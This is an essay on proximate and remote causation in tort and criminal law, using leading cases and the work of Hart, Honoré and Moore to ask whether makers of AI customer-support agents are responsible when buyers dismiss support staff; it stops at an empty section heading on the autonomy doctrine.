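# Proximate cause, the length of the causal chain, and the responsibility of technology makers for harm

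## Proximate and remote causes: the question and its terms

A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to a harm for the person behind the cause to be held responsible for the harm. A remote cause also contributes to the harm, but too weakly, indirectly or accidentally for that person to be held responsible. Lawyers in English-speaking countries use the two terms mainly in criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), when a long series of events separates what someone did from the resulting injury. Philosophers ask how close the connection must be for blame in general, and neither group agrees on an answer. Makers of technology are a hard case because they build things that other people choose to buy and use.

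### A chain with six links

Suppose a company sells an AI customer-support agent, a program that answers customers' questions and settles routine complaints with little human help. A firm with 100 support staff buys it, and some months later dismisses 40 of them. The company is the maker, the firm is the buyer, and any one of the 40 is the worker. The chain from the maker to the worker runs like this:

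1. Design: the maker builds software that can handle routine support requests.
2. Marketing: the maker presents it to firms, perhaps as a help to their staff, perhaps as a way to employ fewer people.
3. Purchase: the buyer signs a contract.
4. Staffing decision: the buyer's managers conclude that 60 people and the software can do what 100 people did.
5. Dismissal: the buyer gives 40 people notice.
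6. Lost income: the worker goes without pay, or takes a job that pays less.

The maker acts in the first two steps, the maker and buyer share the third, and the buyer acts in the fourth and fifth. Neither company acts in the sixth, where how badly the worker fares depends on savings, benefits and the local job market. If they traced the causes back from the lost income, most people would stop at the buyer and ask for an explanation. Should they continue to the maker? If so, why not go further, to whoever taught the maker's engineers to program?

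The numbers are realistic. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, quotes Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who said he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 while AI agents took on roughly half of the customer conversations. Salesforce makes those agents itself, so responsibility does not have to be divided between maker and buyer. According to IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026), the ride-hailing company made a smaller cut, shedding nearly 10 per cent of its customer service workforce as it reorganised around AI and a leaner structure. Because Uber had two motives, an outsider cannot tell how many of those jobs were lost because of the software.

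### The but-for test

To be a close cause of a harm, an act must first be a cause of it. Lawyers call this first requirement cause in fact, and they usually check it with the but-for test: an act is a cause in fact if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* traces the test's appeal to the fact that people care whether an act made a difference to what happened, both when they explain events and when they assign blame.

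In the support desk example, if the buyer would have kept all 100 people without the software, then the design, the sale and the staffing decision are all causes in fact of the worker's loss. If the buyer had lost its largest client and would have dismissed the same 40 people anyway, the software is not a cause in fact, regardless of what the maker promised in its advertisements.

The but-for test rules some things out, but it still counts a great many things as causes. Suppose the software's inventor took up computing only because of an inspiring schoolteacher. Without the teacher, there would have been no software and no dismissals, so the teacher is a but-for cause of 40 lost jobs. So are the teacher's parents. In *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, the legal scholar Yuval Abrams (2023) points out that the test includes every ancestor of the defendant and always includes the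 plaintiff, since the worker could not have lost this job without first accepting it. Nobody wants to hold the teacher liable. Abrams doesn't count this against the but-for test as an account of causation, because causation is only one requirement for liability, but something other than the test has to exclude people like the teacher.

The but-for test also misses some causes. Suppose two arsonists, acting separately, set forest fires that meet and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the test counts neither arsonist's act as a cause. This is overdetermination, in which more than one cause was enough for the harm and no single one was necessary. The legal philosopher John Gardner's *Causation in the Law*, which shares its title with the encyclopedia entry, sets out the best-known repair, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under NESS, an act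 is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. The first fire, the dry weather and the wooden walls make one such set, and the second fire with the same weather and walls makes another, so both arsonists' acts are causes. Where the but-for test fails, an act that passes a substitute of this kind also counts as a cause in fact.

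### Bacon's maxim

The classic formula for the narrowing comes from the English lawyer and philosopher Francis Bacon. The first rule in his *Maxims of the Law*, printed in 1630, is *in jure non remota causa, sed proxima spectatur* ("in law, look to the near cause, not the remote one"). His reason was practical. "It were infinite for the law to judge the causes of causes," he wrote, so judges should consider only the immediate cause.

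In Bacon's first example, a man grants an adviser an annuity, a yearly payment, in return for counsel. The adviser commits treason and goes to prison, where the man cannot reach him. Bacon held that the man could not stop paying, because the near cause of the missing advice is the imprisonment, which the adviser did not choose. The adviser did choose the treason, but Bacon considered it too remote to count, even though it was only one step further back.

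Bacon made exceptions to the rule for fraud and crime. A fraudster may pass a scheme through many hands and stages, and Bacon held that the law should look to the corrupt beginning and treat the whole series as one act. He treated crime the same way unless something had fully interrupted it. Suppose a man fires a pistol at his enemy, intending murder, and misses. He throws the pistol down and runs. The enemy chases him, meaning to kill him, and he turns and stabs the enemy dead. The last step alone would count as self-defence, but Bacon treated the killing as a continuation of the original attempt at murder. In both exceptions, the first actor's purpose connects steps that the general rule would treat separately. Selling support software is neither fraud nor attempted murder, but anyone who wants to hold the maker responsible, and not just the buyer, will be tempted to appeal to the maker's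 purpose in the same way.

It is uncertain how far the maxim guided courts. Abrams cites the American scholar Joseph Beale, who wrote in 1920 that lawyers seemed to have ignored it for two centuries. Beale found no heading for proximate cause in any legal digest before the end of the eighteenth century. The phrase was standard in England and America by the middle of the nineteenth century, and scholars have complained about it ever since. In 2010 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, put "proximate cause" in parentheses after "scope of liability" and said it hoped to drop the older phrase altogether. Courts still use it, and they have several competing tests of what makes a cause proximate, of which foreseeability is the most familiar.

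A cause can be "near" even if it is far from the harm in space or time. Someone who posts poisoned sweets across a continent is still a poisoner. Abrams suggests a more exact sense of the word, in which nearness always compares two causes of the same harm. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab a third, the first person's contribution reaches the victim only through the second person's act, so the stabbing is the closer cause. By this measure, the buyer at the support desk is a closer cause than the maker, because whatever the maker did reached the worker through the buyer's staffing decision.

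That ranking does not settle how far back to trace responsibility. Abrams proposes, against the dominant view among legal scholars, tracing back from the injury and stopping once someone has absorbed the responsibility. A victim who can recover in full from the stabber has nothing left to claim from the knife's seller or manufacturer. If the stabber is legally incompetent, the search may move back a step. In the case of the dismissals, the worker would claim against the buyer first, and against the maker only if the buyer was for some legal reason not liable.

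### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the argument about makers is confused because the word "responsible" has several senses. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* takes as its starting point. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role-responsibility). He insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors thought he was sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). A court held him responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility).

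Causal responsibility concerns only what produced what, so a storm or a piece of software can have it. Moral responsibility means that someone is a fit target for praise or blame. Two cases from Abrams illustrate the difference. In the first, a man poisons another's food, but the intended victim dies of a heart attack before eating. The poisoner is to blame for a great deal, but he did not cause the death. In the second, a man shoots someone he has mistaken, with good reason, for an attacker. He caused an injury but may deserve no blame for it.

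A person is ordinarily to blame for an event only if they had some influence over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives this as a condition of moral responsibility and adds that computers can obscure the link between a person's actions and their consequences. The link is easier to follow at the support desk than in a plane crash to which a software fault contributed, because there is a sales contract and presumably a headcount plan.

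Legal responsibility means having to answer in law for something that has gone wrong, and a person can have it without having helped cause what went wrong. When a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist in the course of work, the driver's employer is legally responsible for the injury. Gardner explains that this holds whether or not the employer did anything to cause the accident.

Blame is also distinct from a duty to compensate. In the same accident, the employer has to pay even if it trained and supervised the driver impeccably. Conversely, a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody deserves blame but owes no one compensation. A person could therefore think the maker of the support software blameless and still want it to help pay for the worker's retraining, or find its advertising contemptible and still think it owes the worker nothing.

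Harm is also different from wrong. A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong violates a right or a duty. A teacher who fails a bad exam paper may set back the student's interests without wronging the student. A stranger who crosses a farmer's field without permission and leaves no trace wrongs the farmer but does no harm.

The worker has suffered a harm but may not have been wronged by anyone, since a great deal of economic loss is lawful. A court would consider early on whether there was a wrong. Judges use proximate cause to connect a harm to conduct for which the law already provides some ground of liability. A worker who sued the maker would have to establish that ground, usually by showing that the maker had broken a duty, and could not win merely by showing that the causal chain was short. The legal doctrine is still useful for thinking about makers, but mostly as a source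 of ideas for a moral question.

### The claim about labour-saving marketing

Imagine that two makers sell identical automated support agents. One advertises quicker answers and happier customers, and the other advertises that 60 people can now do the work of 100. Each sells to a firm with 100 support staff, and each firm dismisses 40. Many people feel that the second maker is more responsible for the dismissals. One way to express this feeling is that a labour-saving pitch, meaning marketing that presents a product as a way to employ fewer people, shortens the causal chain. On this view, the second maker is closer to the dismissed workers in that chain because it offered the job cuts as the product's benefit, while the first merely sold a useful tool.

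Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent called Ava, made such a pitch when it spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York that read "Stop hiring humans". In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack (2026), says the slogan was about a category of work, mostly mass emailing, and announces that the company retired the slogan in August 2026. He also says that customers do not fire their sales staff when they install Ava, and that every team he has watched was larger a year later. These are a seller's claims about his own customers, and he gives no headcounts from before and after. If he is right, a product bluntly advertised as a replacement for workers displaced few of the people the slogan seemed to be aimed at.

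A sales pitch can also describe a product's output in terms of jobs without using a slogan. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story about the payments company, says an assistant built on OpenAI's technology did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents" within its first month. The 2024 figure measures work done and does not establish that Klarna dismissed anyone. A prospective buyer could read it as 700 salaries to save or as the extra capacity of 700 workers.

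Carmichael-Jack does accept one kind of responsibility. He writes that companies that build tools like Ava ought to campaign for policies that return the gains to the people whose work is changing. In Hart's terms this is closest to role-responsibility, a duty that comes with a position, and a maker can accept it without admitting blame or owing any particular worker money. The claim about the shortened chain implies a greater responsibility, but it is open to dispute because the buyer still decides how many people to employ. The pitch may change the maker's aims and the buyer's reasons without removing any link from the chain.

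## How the law tells a proximate cause from a remote one

Courts use different tests for proximate cause, and an actor who looks close to a harm under one can look remote under another. Most of the leading cases are about fires and explosions, so the tests have to be adapted somewhat before they can be applied to a dismissal from a support desk.

### Directness

Under the directness test, a wrongdoer is liable for every consequence that follows from the wrongful act, however surprising, unless an independent cause intervenes.

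The classic case is *Scott v Shepherd*, decided in England in 1773. A lad named Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a crowded market house in Milborne Port, Somerset. It landed on Yates's stall. Willis picked it up and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates's goods. It then landed on Ryal's stall, and Ryal threw it again to save his own goods. It hit Scott in the face and burst, and he lost an eye. Scott won £100 from Shepherd.

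In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), the New York Court of Appeals reviewed the squib case and found that the judges who agreed on the result had disagreed about the reason. One held that throwing the squib was illegal, so Shepherd had to answer for everything that came of it. Another treated Shepherd as if he had thrown it in Scott's face himself. Chief Justice De Grey regarded the later throws as a continuation of the first, because Willis and Ryal had acted under "a compulsive necessity for their own safety" and not as free agents. William Blackstone dissented, and much of the argument was about which form of legal action Scott should have used, so the case is a weaker authority on causation than its fame suggests.

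The Court of Appeal's *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921) is the firmest statement of the rule. Dockworkers were hoisting cases of benzine out of a ship's hold when they carelessly let the sling knock a board into it. The board struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The owners claimed almost £200,000 from the charterers, who were legally responsible for the dockworkers' conduct. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although some damage to the ship could be expected. The court held the charterers liable. Lord Justice Scrutton held that foresight helps a court decide whether an act was negligent, but once an act is found negligent, the actor is liable for any damage "directly traceable to the negligent act", whatever kind of damage it is.

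This rule is appealing because someone has to bear the loss, and the careless party seems a better candidate than the innocent one. But it often imposes liability out of proportion to the carelessness. In *Polemis*, letting a sling swing into a board was an ordinary sort of carelessness, and it destroyed a ship. The word "direct" is also vague, so a court that relies on it needs some way to decide which later causes are independent enough to interrupt the sequence.

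### Foreseeability

Forty years later the Privy Council rejected directness as the test in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. Furnace oil had spilled from the ship into Sydney Harbour and drifted under a wharf where men were welding. The oil caught fire and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. He also found that the oil had done slight damage by congealing on the slipways, but the dock's owners claimed nothing for this.

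Those findings were enough for liability under *Polemis*, because the spill had done some foreseeable damage and the fire followed directly from the spill. The Australian judges therefore thought they were bound to hold the defendant liable. Viscount Simonds, giving the Privy Council's judgment, replaced directness with foreseeability. Under his test, a negligent person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

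Simonds thought it unfair that a person whose slight lapse had some trivial foreseeable result should also be liable for every unforeseeable result, however grave. He also argued that the old rule in *Polemis* treated victims arbitrarily. If a careless act did the same unforeseeable damage to two neighbours, and also did one of them some trifling damage that anyone could have foreseen, that neighbour would recover for everything and the other would recover nothing. Finally, since the law judges whether people were careless by what they ought to have foreseen, he thought it natural to limit their liability by the same standard. One of the Australian judges had remarked that an ordinary man, asked what caused the fire, would unhesitatingly blame the oil. Simonds replied that this was wisdom after the event.

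The Privy Council did not expect the foreseeability test to change the outcome of many cases, and the test does not always favour the defendant. Simonds added that a person who could have foreseen the intervening events should not escape liability merely because the damage was indirect. That remark matters more to a maker of support software than the discussion of burning oil, because the maker affects workers only indirectly.

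Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. In 1963 the House of Lords allowed a boy to recover for burns after a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. A year later a factory worker lost his case after a colleague dropped a lid into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted over him. The judges held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. It is hard to see why "burns" was the right description of the boy's harm but too broad for the factory worker's.

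Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, argues, more fundamentally, that the foreseeability test repeats the question of fault. A court that finds someone negligent has already found that they should have foreseen some harm. If that harm is the one that happened, asking again whether it was foreseeable cannot give a different answer. The same is true of any harm the person intended or actually foresaw. The test adds something only when the harm that happened differs from the harm that made the conduct faulty. In *The Wagon Mound*, for example, the foreseeable harm was fouled slipways and the actual harm was a fire. Moore says that in such cases the court really wants to know whether the two harms match, and that foreseeability is a poor way to find out.

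### Harm within the risk

Under the harm-within-the-risk test, an actor is liable only for "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The American Law Institute adopted the test in section 29 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, and Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter for law students, presents it as the basic rule.

Moore credits the standard illustration to the first Restatement, of 1934. Someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. It does not explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death. Dropping the can was negligent because it might explode and hurt someone. Bleeding from a cut was not part of that risk, so the person who dropped the can is not liable for the death. The example also shows how this test differs from foreseeability, since anyone can foresee that a heavy can might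 cut a toe.

Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* gives another example, in which a driver is speeding recklessly when a boulder falls on the car and injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed the car at any other speed, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the injury. But the driver is not liable, because the injury did not result from the risks that make speeding reckless, such as losing control or failing to stop.

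The test exists because fault always concerns something in particular. Moore calls the resulting difficulty the "fit problem" and illustrates it with a man who swings a stick at a woman's face, meaning to put out her left eye. She turns and loses her right ear instead. A court has to decide whether a lost ear is close enough to a lost eye to count as what he meant to do. This looks more like a question about his state of mind than about causation, as defenders of the test openly say.

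Moore objects that the harm-within-the-risk test compares only the harm risked and the harm that happened, not how one led to the other. In one example, a man sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing the blast will almost certainly kill a guard on the far side. He lights the fuse and leaves, and the fuse goes out. Then lightning relights it, the bomb explodes, and the guard dies. Under the usual doctrines, the man did not legally cause that death. But he is liable under the harm-within-the-risk test, because a guard killed by the blast is exactly the harm he foresaw.

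A defender of the test could describe the risk more narrowly, as the risk that this fuse, lit by this man, would kill the guard. That gives the right result in the lightning case, but it would also excuse wrongdoers when a foreseeable injury happens in an unexpected way, and courts normally hold them liable. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, instead makes an exception for a harm that is within the risk but "too remote or accidental in its occurrence". To apply that exception, courts must decide which harms are too remote, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

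### Open judgments of policy

Some American scholars of the 1920s concluded that judges had no test and were weighing consequences. Henry Edgerton, writing in 1924, thought courts should balance social interests, such as deterring carelessness, against individual ones, such as the unfairness of surprising someone with a large bill. Leon Green thought "proximate cause" was just the label a court attached to the result. Other policy-based approaches use fixed rules instead of balancing interests case by case. At common law, for example, nobody could be guilty of homicide if the victim lived more than a year and a day after the injury.

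The best-known fixed rule is the "first house" rule, which comes from *Ryan*. Under this rule, a railway paid only for buildings that its sparks lit directly, not for others that caught fire from those buildings. On 15 July 1854, in Syracuse, a badly managed or faulty railway engine set fire to the railway's own woodshed. Heat and sparks spread the fire to Ryan's house, 130 feet away, which burned down along with several others. The New York Court of Appeals held that the railway owed Ryan nothing.

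Judge Hunt presented this partly as a finding about causation. Whether a fire spreads, he wrote, depends on the wind, the weather and the materials of the neighbouring buildings, none of which the railway controls. But he admitted that fires spread fairly often, and he relied more on what would happen under a different rule. If a careless owner had to pay for every house the fire burned, no private fortune would be large enough. A householder can insure his own house but not his neighbour's, so Hunt thought it better for each to insure his own. Moore reports that the rule's defenders justified it as a subsidy to a young railway industry, but Hunt was worried about everyone who burned wood, coal, gas or oil in a crowded town.

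The policy approach has the advantage of candour, but courts can weigh almost anything, so neither party can predict the result. Moore has a deeper objection. He argues that if damages exist to make people repair the harms they culpably cause, a court has to find out who caused the harm, which it cannot do by weighing interests such as those of railways.

### *Palsgraf*: two judges, two questions

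The New York Court of Appeals, in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928), split four to three over what kind of question it was deciding. A man carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper jumped aboard a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to pull him in and another pushed him from behind. The parcel, which contained fireworks, fell onto the rails and exploded. The shock knocked over some scales further along the platform, and they hit Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

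Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, dismissed Palsgraf's claim without ruling on proximate cause, which he called "foreign to the case before us". He reasoned that even if the guards were careless with the passenger's parcel, they were not careless towards her, because nothing about a bundle wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to a woman standing many feet away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Palsgraf had to show a wrong to herself, and a wrong to someone else was not enough.

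Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. A driver who races down Broadway does wrong whether or not he hits anyone. Andrews thought anyone injured by a careless act could sue, limited only by proximate cause. He based that limit on convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice", and wrote, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's fire rule. If sparks from a careless railway set fire to a man's house and then to his neighbour's, the man can recover from the railway but the neighbour cannot, although the railway's carelessness harmed both.

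Andrews did offer some guides, among them whether the sequence was natural and continuous, whether there were too many intervening causes, and what a prudent person would have foreseen. He would have let Palsgraf keep her damages under these guides. He took the explosion as given and reasoned that it was quite likely to injure someone standing 25 or 30 feet away. Cardozo instead asked what was foreseeable from the parcel. Most of their disagreement about foreseeability comes from this choice of starting point, and neither opinion gives a rule for making it.

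In the dismissed worker's case, a court following Andrews would look for a careless act by the maker and then consider how far its effects should count. A court following Cardozo would first ask whether the maker had violated one of the worker's own rights, and a broken promise to the buyer would not be enough.

### Fragile victims and intended harms

Two settled doctrines fit badly with the emphasis on foresight. The first is the thin-skull rule, under which a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him. Someone who gives a mild blow to a person with an unusually thin skull is therefore liable for the death that follows. The Open Casebook chapter on fortuity contrasts the boulder case with *Vosburg*, in which a simple kick to the leg in a classroom did serious harm and the defendant had to pay for all of it.

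The thin-skull rule covers weaknesses the victim already had, but not freakish events that come later. Gardner imagines a man who would have survived a stabbing, but drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. His attacker is unlikely to be legally responsible for the death. English judges kept the thin-skull rule after *The Wagon Mound*, and one way to reconcile the two is to say that the kind of injury must be foreseeable but its extent need not be. Counsel for the charterers had argued for this distinction in *Polemis*, without success. It works tolerably well when a kick cripples someone, but less well when a kick kills, unless death counts as a greater extent of injury rather than a different kind.

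The second doctrine is the maxim that no harm is too remote if the actor intended it. Intention seems to strengthen a causal connection that would otherwise be too weak, an effect Moore jokingly calls its "supposed aphrodisiac powers". Cardozo treated deliberate harm separately in *Palsgraf* and allowed that someone who attacks one person and hits another by mistake may be liable to the second. Bacon similarly made exceptions for fraud and crime.

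In *Ryan*, Judge Hunt noticed that in the older cases where courts had held defendants liable for distant consequences, the defendant had usually acted deliberately, even if he had not wanted the damage. In one case, a balloonist landed in a stranger's garden, and a crowd rushed in and trampled the vegetables. The court held him liable for the crowd's damage as well as his own because he had more or less invited the crowd in. So liability can extend further along the causal chain when the defendant meant to do the act, and further still when he meant the harm.

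The maxim has limits. Moore also lists as settled law that a defendant is not liable for harm that comes about by a freakish route, including one that is freakish compared with what the defendant planned. And the maxim removes only the defence of remoteness. A shopkeeper who opens next door to a rival may intend to take the rival's customers, but owes nothing for succeeding, because competing for customers is not a wrong. A maker who wants its software to replace support staff is in a similar position until someone shows that replacing them was wrongful. Psychologists have tested whether intention changes how people see the causation itself or only how much they blame.

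### A fact about causation or a decision about responsibility

When a court calls a cause proximate, it may be describing how the harm happened or saying who should pay. Edgerton, Green and Andrews took the second view. The best evidence for it is that courts draw the line in different places. New York did not make railways pay for the second house a fire burned and some other states did, although fire spreads the same way in all of them. In an Open Casebook example, a driver carelessly backs into a trauma surgeon's parked car, the surgeon gets to the hospital late, and a patient dies in the care of an inexperienced intern. People can agree on every step and still disagree about whether the driver should pay for the death. For the same reason, the American Law Institute prefers the term "scope of liability".

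Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré took the other side. Their 1959 book *Causation in the Law* traced the legal rules to ordinary ways of talking about causes. They called their opponents "causal minimalists" for recognising only cause in fact as truly causal. Gardner thinks the minimalists infer too much from the fact that courts choose which causes to attach liability to. It doesn't follow that the differences between those causes are inventions. Courts also choose to care whether a person made any causal contribution at all, and that doesn't turn cause in fact into a matter of policy. He calls policy versus causation a "false contrast", since holding people responsible for what they cause is itself a policy, and a very old one. Modern judges often talk like minimalists because minimalist scholars taught them to, so the way they talk is little evidence that minimalism is right.

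The two approaches can lead to the same result. In the boulder case, a minimalist says that falling rocks are not among the risks of speeding. Someone who thinks the question is causal can say that the driver's presence at that spot caused the injury, while the excess speed itself did not. Moore judges that the two approaches sort cases about equally well. He also connects the dispute to the purpose of tort law. If tort law exists to do justice between the person who caused a harm and the person who suffered it, real causation has to matter. If it exists to encourage efficient precautions, as many legal economists believe, a court might do better to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

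The cases seem to fit a mixed view best, in which some limits are decisions by the courts and others reflect differences in what happened. The first house rule is hard to read as anything except a decision, because the fire consumed the second house just as it consumed the first. The case of a stabbed man who bleeds to death does seem to differ in what happened from that of one who drowns under a collapsed bridge, although Gardner thinks that even there courts sometimes set the limit by considering which risks the attacker ought to bear.

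Someone who argues that marketing a technology as labour-saving makes its maker a closer cause of harm has to show how the marketing affected the sequence of events. An argument only that the maker should bear more of the cost doesn't require this, and can rest on the maker's aims, profits or candour.

### The tests at the support desk

Suppose the software is a cause in fact of the 40 dismissals. The table shows how each test would apply to the maker who advertises a helpful tool and to the maker who advertises that 60 people can do the work of 100.

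| Test | What a court would ask | Helpful-tool maker | Labour-saving maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Did an independent cause take over after the sale? | Probably yes: the buyer's staffing decision | Less clear, since the buyer may have acted on a reason the maker supplied |
| Foreseeability | Would a reasonable maker have expected job losses? | Yes | Yes, and the maker advertised them |
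| Harm within the risk | Is a lost job one of the risks that made the sale faulty? | No answer until someone names the fault | No answer until someone names the fault |
| Policy | Would it be fair and useful to make the maker pay? | Open | Open, with the pitch as one more consideration |

Foreseeability is the easiest test to meet, so it does little to distinguish the two makers. Anyone who sells software that handles routine complaints can expect some customers to employ fewer people to handle them. The labour-saving maker cannot deny having thought of this, but the other maker should have thought of it too, and the test depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Arguing that the dismissals came about indirectly would not help either maker, given what Simonds said about foreseeable intervening events. But foreseeability limits the liability of people who have already done something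 wrong, and neither maker has yet done anything a court would call careless.

The harm-within-the-risk test exposes this gap because a court cannot apply it without first identifying a fault. If the fault is that the software leaks customers' data, the risk is to customers, and the dismissals fall outside it. If the fault is that the maker exaggerated, and 60 people with the software cannot do the work of 100, one danger is that buyers will dismiss people they still need. The lost jobs then fall within the risk, although Cardozo would ask whether the maker had wronged the workers or only the buyer it misled. If the advertisement was accurate and the software works, the only fault left to allege is selling a product that replaces labour. The lost jobs are clearly within that risk, but anyone who alleges this fault has assumed that replacing labour is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

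## When another person's free choice comes between act and harm

When critics accuse a technology maker of putting people out of work, its managers can reply that the employer made the decision. This reply has a basis in legal doctrine. Lawyers call another person's act an intervening act if it comes after the first actor's act and helps to produce the harm. If it also relieves the first actor of responsibility, they call it a superseding cause or, in England, a *novus actus interveniens* ("a new act coming between"). Hart and Honoré gave the doctrine its best-known defence.

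### Where the search for a cause stops

When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people name only the match as the cause. They treat the oxygen as a mere condition. Hart and Honoré wanted to state the rule that people follow when they make this distinction, and Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides their answer into three steps:

1. A cause must at least pass the but-for test or a substitute such as NESS.
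2. Of the many things that meet this requirement, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal events can be causes. The rest are background conditions.
3. Even a free act or an abnormal event is not the cause if another one comes between it and the harm.

What counts as abnormal depends on the setting and on who is asking. In a laboratory built to keep oxygen out, oxygen can be the cause of a fire. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, repeats Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an international food agency blames the government because it failed to build up reserves as other countries have. A free human act can qualify as a cause without being compared with what is normal.

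In Hart and Honoré's example of a free act that ends the search for a cause, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, even if the first had wanted the forest to burn. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the fire back through the breeze to the cigarette.

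*Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) traces the different treatment of a person and a breeze to the philosophy of action. Some philosophers think that an act under one person's control cannot also be someone else's doing. On this view, if the second man chose to pour the petrol, the fire is his doing and therefore not the first man's.

Only a fully voluntary act breaks the causal chain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a set of teaching notes, lists conditions that make an act less than fully voluntary, including ignorance, duress, a predicament that the first actor created, and the lack of a fair choice. Hart and Honoré also made two exceptions for fully voluntary acts. One applies when the first actor provides an opportunity that people are known to exploit, such as by leaving a car unlocked where theft is common. The other applies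 when the first actor gives the second a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading him.

Lipton thinks the account clears too many people of causing harm. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open. A boy who knows the lift is not there pretends to be the operator and invites a visitor to step in. Hart and Honoré say the boy's trick breaks the connection between the carelessness and the visitor's injury. Lipton replies that people might well blame only the boy and still call the open shaft a cause, especially if he was just seizing a chance for mischief. He proposes asking whether the first act made the harm significantly more likely. Leaving the shaft open did, unless the boy was so intent on harm that he would have found another way.

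Lipton's question is useful to ask about the support desk. The buyer resembles the boy who was set on doing harm if it had already decided to cut 40 jobs and would have sent the work abroad had the software not existed, but not if it considered cuts only after seeing what the software could do.

### Whether the employer's decision supersedes the sale

Moore gives the conditions under which courts treat a later human act as superseding an earlier one. In Moore's list, the later actor:

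- acts after the first actor, and not together with him;
- makes a significant causal difference to the harm;
- acts independently of any motive that the first actor supplied;
- is gravely culpable in bringing about the harm, usually by intending it or sometimes by being reckless about it, and not just by being careless;
- controls his own body, so that he is not asleep, in shock or under hypnosis;
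- is free from coercion by threats, natural necessity or a sense of legal duty;
- is a responsible agent, and so not a young child, insane or very drunk.

A second version of the prison-wall case illustrates these conditions. A passing stranger, rather than lightning, relights the fuse of the abandoned bomb because he enjoys explosions. The usual doctrine again holds that the bomber did not legally cause the guard's death. The stranger had his own motive, nobody forced him, and anyone who sets off a bomb for fun is at least reckless about who may be near it. The bomber would be responsible if he had paid the stranger to relight the fuse, because the stranger's motive would no longer be independent. He would also be responsible if the stranger had carelessly dropped a match, because the stranger would not be culpable enough to relieve him of responsibility.

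The buyer that dismisses 40 support staff easily meets most of the conditions. Its managers act after the sale, their decision ends the jobs, and they are sane adults in control of their bodies. An ordinary staffing decision is free in the relevant sense, even if the managers say competitors left them no choice, because commercial pressure is neither a threat nor a legal duty. They usually wanted to save money before they met the maker, although a labour-saving pitch may have given them a more specific motive.

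The culpability condition is the difficult one. Moore explains culpability mainly by what the later actor intends, and the buyer knows that each dismissed worker will lose a wage, since it hopes to save those wages. If knowledge and intention are enough, the buyer meets this condition too. But intending a result is culpable only when the person ought not to bring it about. A surgeon intends every cut she makes, but she is not normally culpable for them. An employer that gives proper notice to staff it no longer needs is normally acting within the law, and few people would call this grave wrongdoing. On this reading of culpability, the dismissal does not supersede the sale.

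Hart and Honoré's version gives the maker little more protection. The buyer deliberately exploits a situation that the maker created, so the search for a cause would ordinarily stop with the buyer. But software that does the work of support staff gives buyers an opportunity to employ fewer of them, and a maker who knows that customers often take that opportunity is in the same position as the driver who left the car unlocked. If the maker also urged the buyer to cut jobs, the exception for supplied reasons applies too.

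"The employer decided" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds. A worker who sued the software's maker would still almost certainly lose, but the reason would be that the maker of working, honestly described software has broken no duty to the worker, not that the employer made a free choice. Courts developed the doctrine of superseding causes to decide which of several wrongdoers should answer for an injury, so it fits badly where the nearest actor, here the employer, has done nothing unlawful.

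### The autonomy doctrine and its critics

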